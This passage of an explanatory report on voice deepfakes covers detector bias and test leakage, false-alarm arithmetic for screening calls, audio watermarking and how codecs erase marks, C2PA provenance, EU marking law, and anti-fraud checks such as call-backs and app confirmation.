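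These gaps are small compared with the effect of an unfamiliar attack, which raised the EER to around 30% for everyone. Detection may be less accurate for other groups than for either gender, but there is hardly any data to check this. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 datasets. Only 19 report how many women and men they contain, 25 cover a single language, and labels for age, accent or disability are almost entirely missing.

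### Test speech that the models already know

The same audit found that many deepfake collections take their genuine speech from the same few sources. For example, volunteers read books aloud for the LibriVox project, and researchers turned those recordings into LibriSpeech, LibriTTS, LJ Speech and Multilingual LibriSpeech, which others then used to build deepfake collections. A detector trained on one collection and tested on another may therefore be tested on speakers and microphones from its training data, even though the collections' different names make the test look independent.

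Pre-trained encoders add another route for leakage:

1. A self-supervised model such as XLS-R learns from a huge set of recordings, which includes Multilingual LibriSpeech.
2. The organisers of a benchmark, here ASVspoof 5, take their genuine clips from Multilingual LibriSpeech and have new fakes made.
3. Engineers build a detector on XLS-R and test it on the benchmark. The encoder may have heard some of the genuine clips before, but it can't have heard the fakes.

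The encoder's features may be slightly different for recordings it was trained on, and a classifier could learn to treat that difference as a sign of real speech. This would lower the error rate on the benchmark but would not help on a call, because the encoder was not trained on the customer's voice. Staněk and colleagues mapped the overlap between collections but did not measure this effect, and its size is unknown.

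All the real clips in the Podonos test come from VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS, which are among the most widely used sources of training data. Even with private labels, a detector could recognise many of them from its training data and call everything else fake. The test would be more convincing with real speech recorded for the purpose.

ARCAS's results hint that a detector can learn which labelling rule goes with which kind of recording. It labelled as fake nearly all the real VCTK recordings that had been through the codecs in *CodecFake+*, including EnCodec. In ASVspoof 5, it accepted nearly all the real recordings that had been through EnCodec. Both results match the labels in their collections, but they contradict each other. Different bit rates or recording conditions may instead explain the contradiction.

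### One million calls

Suppose a detector screens a million calls, one in 10,000 of which is fake, and that both of its error rates are exactly Teffic-Audio's 1.454%. There are 100 fakes and 999,900 genuine calls:

fakes caught = 100 × 0.98546 ≈ 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01454 ≈ 14,500

Only about one alarm in 149 is right. If an employee spends two minutes on each, the false ones take about 485 hours.

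In general, if p is the share of calls that are fake, d the share of fakes caught and f the share of genuine calls flagged,

share of alarms that are right = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

With p this small, the result depends mainly on f. A stricter threshold reduces f at the cost of more missed fakes. How many more depends on the shape of the two sets of scores. If both follow bell curves of equal width, an EER of 1.454% corresponds to a d′ of 4.365, and

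z(d) = 4.365 + z(f)

For f = 0.1%, z(f) is −3.090, so z(d) is 1.275 and d is about 90%. Other thresholds give:

| Genuine calls flagged | False alarms | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.454% | 14,500 | 99 | 1 | 1 in 149 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 74 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 54 | 46 | 84% |

To make most alarms correct, the operator has to miss more than a quarter of the fakes. Real detectors may do worse than these curves imply, because a few very confident mistakes can worsen results at the low false-alarm rates in the lower rows. Those rates are also hard to verify. The Podonos test has 2,262 real clips, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.04%, and the test can't establish a rate of 0.01%.

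### What the accuracy supports

Detection works best as triage on calls that are already unusual. Suppose a bank screens only requests to send a large sum to a new account, and one in 100 of these calls is fake. If the detector misses 1.454% of fake calls and wrongly flags 1.454% of real ones, about 41% of the calls it flags would be fake. That is accurate enough to justify delaying a payment for a further check. A newsroom or social media platform can also use the scores to choose which recordings staff examine first.

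Counting alarms is a bad way to estimate how common deepfakes are. In the example of a million calls, the detector flags about 1.5% of calls, nearly 150 times the true share of deepfakes.

Detectors aren't accurate enough to justify closing an account, accusing someone of fraud or settling a court case on a score alone. Suppose a disputed recording is as likely to be real as fake. If it is in Polish and the rates from ARCAS's test apply, an alarm would be wrong about one time in five. If someone has played the recording through a loudspeaker and ARCAS labels it real, the chance that it is fake falls only from 50% to about 30%.

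## Watermarks and checks that do not rely on the sound of a voice

Every deepfake detector will label some genuine speech as fake, which King considers a fundamental difficulty. To avoid this problem, generators can watermark their output, so that a program can look for a known signal instead of unknown flaws. Another option is to verify a request in a way that would work even if the caller's voice were a perfect copy.

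### A watermark in the waveform

An audio watermark is a faint signal that listeners shouldn't notice but a matching program can read. AudioSeal and WavMark, two openly released systems, add one to finished speech, so they work with any generator.

AudioSeal consists of two neural networks. As *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains, the first produces a signal w for a given waveform x, and the program adds the two:

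marked speech = x + α · w

Here α sets the strength of the mark, and the second network reads it. Developers train both networks together and distort the marked speech before the second network receives it, so that the mark can survive processing. The training also penalises audible changes, taking into account that loud sounds hide faint ones.

The watermark reader checks for the mark at each moment of the clip. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) counted a clip as marked if the result was positive for at least 80% of it. If someone splices a marked phrase into a genuine recording, the clip falls below that threshold, but the moment-by-moment results can still show where the phrase is.

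WavMark hides a message of up to 32 bits in each second of audio. The watermark reader extracts the bits and counts how many differ from the expected message. If unmarked speech yields random bits, the chance that it exactly matches a 16-bit message is 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶). A million unmarked calls would then produce about 15 false matches, or about 260 if one wrong bit were allowed. In the earlier example, also of a million calls, the spoofing detector raised about 14,500 false alarms.

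However, unmarked speech may not yield random bits, and confirming a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. Kazempourradi and colleagues had 46 recordings, but they calculate that a watermark reader would have to make no false detections on 3,688 independent recordings to establish a rate below 0.1%.

### Ordinary compression and neural codecs

Waveform watermarks survive ordinary compression well. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which presents AudioSeal, reports a test on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked ten-second clips. After MP3 compression, AudioSeal detected essentially all the marks and WavMark detected 99%, with almost no false alarms.

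Neural codecs do more damage. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) gives these detection rates, with no false alarms for either system:

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| AAC, 64,000 bits per second | 100% | 100% |
| MP3, 32,000 bits per second | 100% | 96.7% |
| DAC, 9 layers | 91.0% | 0% |
| DAC, 8 layers | 76.7% | 0% |
| DAC, 7 layers | 55.2% | 0% |

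MP3 and AAC keep the waveform close to the original, while a neural codec rebuilds it from tokens and loses any faint signal that the tokens don't record. AudioSeal may do better on DAC because its training included EnCodec. The paper's own watermark, DeltaMark, was detectable in 96.5% of clips after DAC with seven layers, but in only 6.9% after another codec, TiCodec. *NeuMark* (2026) also found that AudioSeal and WavMark held up well under ordinary signal processing but degraded severely under neural codecs.

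At lower bit rates, a single pass through a codec can erase a watermark. Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026) used AudioSeal to mark speech from Kyutai's conversation system Moshi, then passed it through Mimi (*Tokens Change, Structure Endures*). The detection rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.2%. Mimi did well in 3GPP's listening test for satellite calls, so an ordinary satellite call might erase the mark without anyone intending to.

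### A watermark in the choice of tokens

A speech language model draws each token at random according to the scores it gives the possible tokens, so its provider can hide a watermark in the draws. A secret key selects a list of favoured tokens, and the program adds a small bonus to their scores before sampling.

In the earlier sampling example, three tokens had scores of 2, 1 and 0. If only the second token is on the list and the bonus is 1, the scores become 2, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the second token's probability rises from 24.5% to 46.8%. The model can still choose any token, but over a long passage it uses favoured tokens more often than it otherwise would.

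The reader converts the speech back into tokens and counts the favoured ones. If the list holds a quarter of the codebook, and each token in unmarked speech has a one in four chance of being on it, a clip of n tokens should contain about n/4. The test measures how far the actual count g exceeds that:

z = (g − n/4) / √(n · ¼ · ¾)

With 200 tokens, the expected count is 50 and the denominator is 6.12. A count of 80 gives z = 4.9, which would happen by chance in about two in a million clips.

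Real speech uses some tokens much more than others, so the theoretical odds can be badly wrong. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) presents a method that adds tokens to the list in groups. When Lee and colleagues tried it on Moshi with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged almost all unmarked speech. For their own comparison, they instead set the thresholds by testing unmarked speech.

#### Why re-encoding changes the tokens

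A text watermark detector can read the tokens the model chose, but a speech watermark detector receives only sound and has to encode it into tokens again. Decoding and re-encoding don't reproduce the original vectors exactly, so a vector near the boundary between two codebook entries can end up on the other side. In the earlier codebook with entries (2, 0) and (2, 2), a sound decoded from (2, 2) might be re-encoded as (2.1, 0.9), which is closer to (2, 0), so token 3 becomes token 1. In a codec with several layers, that change also alters the error that the later layers encode.

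Each changed token weakens the mark if its replacement is on the favoured list only by chance. If 60% of tokens stay the same in each round trip, the excess of 30 favoured tokens in the example shrinks to 18 after one trip and about 11 after two, and z falls from 4.9 to 2.9 and then 1.8. Even unaltered audio goes through one round trip, because the reader has to encode it back into tokens to check for the mark.

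When codecs replace a token, though, they usually substitute one that sounds similar. Lee and colleagues counted these substitutions in 20 hours of speech and designed a watermark, Redwing, around them. It gives every token a number, and tokens that often replace each other get similar numbers. For each frame, the secret key determines whether the model favours high or low numbers, and the detector checks whether the recovered tokens follow that pattern. If a token numbered 0.9 turns into one numbered 0.8, most of the evidence for the watermark remains.

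They tested Redwing on Moshi and two text-to-speech models, with thresholds that flagged at most 1% of unmarked speech before any extra processing. These are the detection rates after eight passes through a codec:

| Generator | Codec | Redwing | Simple favoured list | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Mimi (its own) | 80.7% | 8.3% | 22.5%* |
| Moshi | EnCodec | 85.0% | 16.5% | 82.3%* |
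| CosyVoice 3 | its own | 84.7% | 9.2% | 15.1%* |
| CosyVoice 3 | Mimi | 68.8% | 1.2% | 30.0%* |
| MOSS-TTS | its own | 99.8% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| MOSS-TTS | Mimi | 35.9% | 0.3% | 9.3% |

(* The same processing made AudioSeal flag more than 5% of unmarked speech.)

AudioSeal flagged 82.3% of marked speech after EnCodec, but that result is nearly worthless because it also flagged 75.3% of unmarked speech. The table is a stress test, since eight passes are far more than a normal call would involve. Redwing reduced speech quality about as much as the simple list did.

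Cropping a clip or changing its speed misaligns the frames and removes most of the token mark, while waveform marks such as AudioSeal tolerate cropping. Short clips also contain too little evidence of the mark. Of the 116 Moshi answers that Redwing missed after eight Mimi passes, 72 lasted four seconds or less. A provider could embed both kinds of mark, but Lee and colleagues haven't tested how the two interact.

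Most token watermarks show only that a mark is present. *MARC* (2026) describes one that also carries a message, which could, for example, identify the service that made the speech.

### What a missing watermark means

A missing watermark doesn't show that speech is genuine. Anyone can download an open generator such as Llasa or F5-TTS and run it without a watermark. A codec may also have erased the mark, or the person checking for it may not have the right key.

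Suppose one in 100 calls to a bank is fake, and half of the fakes carry a watermark the bank can read. About one in 200 of the calls without a watermark is still fake. This estimate is optimistic because fraudsters can choose a generator that adds no watermark.

Finding a watermark is much better evidence than not finding one, but it does not prove fraud. Plenty of marked speech is legitimate, such as a company's automated announcements. Since AudioSeal is public, someone could also add its mark to a genuine recording to discredit it. Lee and colleagues warn against treating a detection alone as proof of origin.

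### Signed records of origin

A publisher can document genuine recordings instead of marking fakes. The main standard for this is C2PA. A recorder or editing program computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's bytes and puts it in a record of where the file came from and how it was edited. It then signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recompute the hash, which will no longer match if even one byte has changed.

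A digital signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show that the sound was genuine, because a recorder that signs its files would also sign a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker.

Ordinary sharing also breaks the link, because re-encoding or a platform's upload process removes the record or makes it invalid, as Kazempourradi and colleagues explain. C2PA therefore allows software to find the record again using either a watermark that points to it or a fingerprint, which a program computes from the sound and looks up in a register. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests on altered audio, fingerprints recovered more recordings than watermarks did, but a fingerprint only works if someone has registered the original.

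Signed records and fingerprints don't help much on a phone call. A call has no finished file to sign, and the network compresses the speech during transmission and has no place for a C2PA record. A fingerprint can't match words the caller has just spoken. A calling app could sign its own audio, but the signature would identify the account or device without proving that a person was speaking. Signed records are mainly useful to newsrooms, courts and others who receive recordings.

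### Legal duties to mark synthetic audio

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form and to provide a way to detect it. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026) gave existing systems until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

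The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that realistic speech in a specific person's voice needs a mark. They exempt customised voices that let people with disabilities communicate. Providers of unrecorded live content may also omit the mark if marking isn't technically feasible, but only if listeners know that the content is synthetic, so a scam call wouldn't qualify.

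Open-source generators have to comply with the marking rule if someone offers them as complete AI systems. The rule doesn't cover models and other components that aren't systems in themselves, although the Commission encourages their developers to build in marking. Someone who downloads such a model can therefore produce unmarked speech without its developer having broken the rule.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* appeared on 10 June. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have since confirmed that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the code generally requires several layers of marking, including signed metadata and an imperceptible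 watermark, because no single technique is enough for audio. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says signatories must also preserve existing metadata marks, where technically feasible, when their systems transform a file.

The law sets no minimum detection rate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that common EU technical standards for marking are still being prepared. Under the guidelines, marks should withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks, but only as far as is technically feasible. It is therefore unclear whether a watermark that survives MP3 but not Mimi would comply.

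India instead regulates synthetic content through its IT Rules, which govern online intermediaries such as social media platforms. Amendments in 2026 strengthened the requirements for labelling and tracing this content, according to *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026). In the EU, Article 50 does not require platforms that only distribute other people's content to mark it, though the Commission encourages them to preserve existing marks. Rules for platforms can cover deepfakes posted online regardless of the software that produced them, but they don't reach private phone calls, which don't pass through social media platforms.

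### Checks that work even if the voice is perfect

Seth describes a case from Kolkata in which a 67-year-old man received a call that seemed to come from an acquaintance, Ajoy. The caller said that a relative was in hospital and needed money urgently. The man transferred 95,990 rupees in less than an hour, then contacted the real Ajoy, who had never called.

Seth's first rule is to end such a call and ring the person back on a number already saved in the phone. The fraudster would then have to control that person's phone line as well as imitate the voice. A number given by the caller or in an e-mail about the same request is no use, because it may come from the fraudster, and so may a second incoming call, as it did in the Fideuram case. Ringing the real lawyer on a known number would probably have exposed that fraud.

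Families can also agree on a code word for emergencies. It costs nothing, but it works only while it stays secret, and a frightened relative may forget to ask for it.

#### Confirmation in an app

A bank can send the details of a payment to the customer's app and wait for approval. In a secure version, the app holds a private key and signs a random number from the bank together with the amount and the recipient's account:

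response = signature(random number, amount, recipient)

The bank accepts the response only if all three match its own records. Replaying an old response fails because the random number changes each time, and a thief who changes the recipient needs a new signature.

This stops someone who rings the bank in the customer's voice but doesn't control the customer's phone. Approval in the app shows that the customer agrees to a payment, but not whether they have been deceived. It would not have stopped the Kolkata fraud, because the victim wanted to make the payment and would have approved it.

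#### A second approver and a delay

A company can require two people to approve large transfers. If a fraudster could deceive each of them 20% of the time, and they checked the request independently, both would approve a fraudulent request 4% of the time. If the second trusts the first, the figure stays close to 20%. The second approver therefore has to verify the original request, for example by making the call-back. As the Fideuram case showed, confirming that the order came from a real colleague isn't enough.

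A delay on large payments to new accounts gives people time to do this, and makes it harder for a caller to exploit urgency. The bank can also cancel a payment before the money leaves. Recovering money afterwards is less certain, and Fideuram got back only part of what it lost. Seth reports that India's system for reporting financial cyber-fraud had helped to save more than 111 billion rupees by the end of June 2026, and concludes that quick reporting can matter. That total covers all kinds of cyber-fraud, so it doesn't show how much a delay would save in voice-cloning cases. Delays also hold up legitimate payments, some of which are urgent.

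### Live challenges

A live challenge requires the caller to do something during the call that they could not have predicted. The simplest challenge is to repeat a random sentence. This defeats a fraudster who has only prepared recordings, but a text-to-speech system can say any sentence, and some now start speaking within a fraction of a second. Voice conversion can also transform the fraudster's own reply as they speak.

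In harder challenges, the caller has to do something that a generator may handle badly, such as whisper, sing or talk while tapping the phone. These challenges again depend on judging the sound, so they share the main weakness of spoofing detectors, which is that developers can train the next generator on whatever the last one did badly. A bank would need to know how often such a test stops current voice converters, and how often it rejects honest callers who have a sore throat, a speech impairment or a bad line.

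Asking about shared experiences tests what a speaker knows rather than how they sound. This helps only if the answer isn't in stolen e-mails or on social media, and a fraudster who has researched the target may answer better than a real friend who has forgotten the details. The app's random number is also a challenge, but answering it requires a secret key, which can't be obtained from recorded speech.

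### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it needs | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform watermark | A cooperating provider and a reader | Undisclosed use of marked generators | Unmarked generators, many neural codecs |
| Token watermark | Control of sampling, the secret key and the tokeniser | The same, often even after neural codecs | Unmarked generators, short or cropped clips |
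| Signed record | Signing equipment and an intact file or a register | Undetected changes to a signed recording | Live calls, unsigned recordings, staged sound |
| Call-back | A number saved before the request | Impostors who control only the incoming call | A hijacked line, a wrong saved number |
| Code word | A secret agreed in advance | Callers who don't know it | A leaked or forgotten word |
| App confirmation | An enrolled device with a protected key | Callers who impersonate the customer to the bank | A deceived customer, a stolen and unlocked device |
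| Second approver | Someone who checks independently | Fraud that deceives only one person | Approvers who rely on the same false evidence |
| Delay | Time, and someone who uses it to check | Payments that someone questions in time | Fraud that nobody questions |
| Live challenge | An unpredictable task | Prepared recordings, some weaker generators | Generators that can perform the task |

A detector can help to decide which requests to verify with a call-back. In the earlier example of a bank that screens large transfers to new accounts, the detector would flag about 24 of every 1,000 requests, and the bank could call back only those. But if a new generator caused the detector to miss 30% of fakes, those fakes would never get a call-back. For the largest payments, it is safer to call back every time, however genuine the voice seems.
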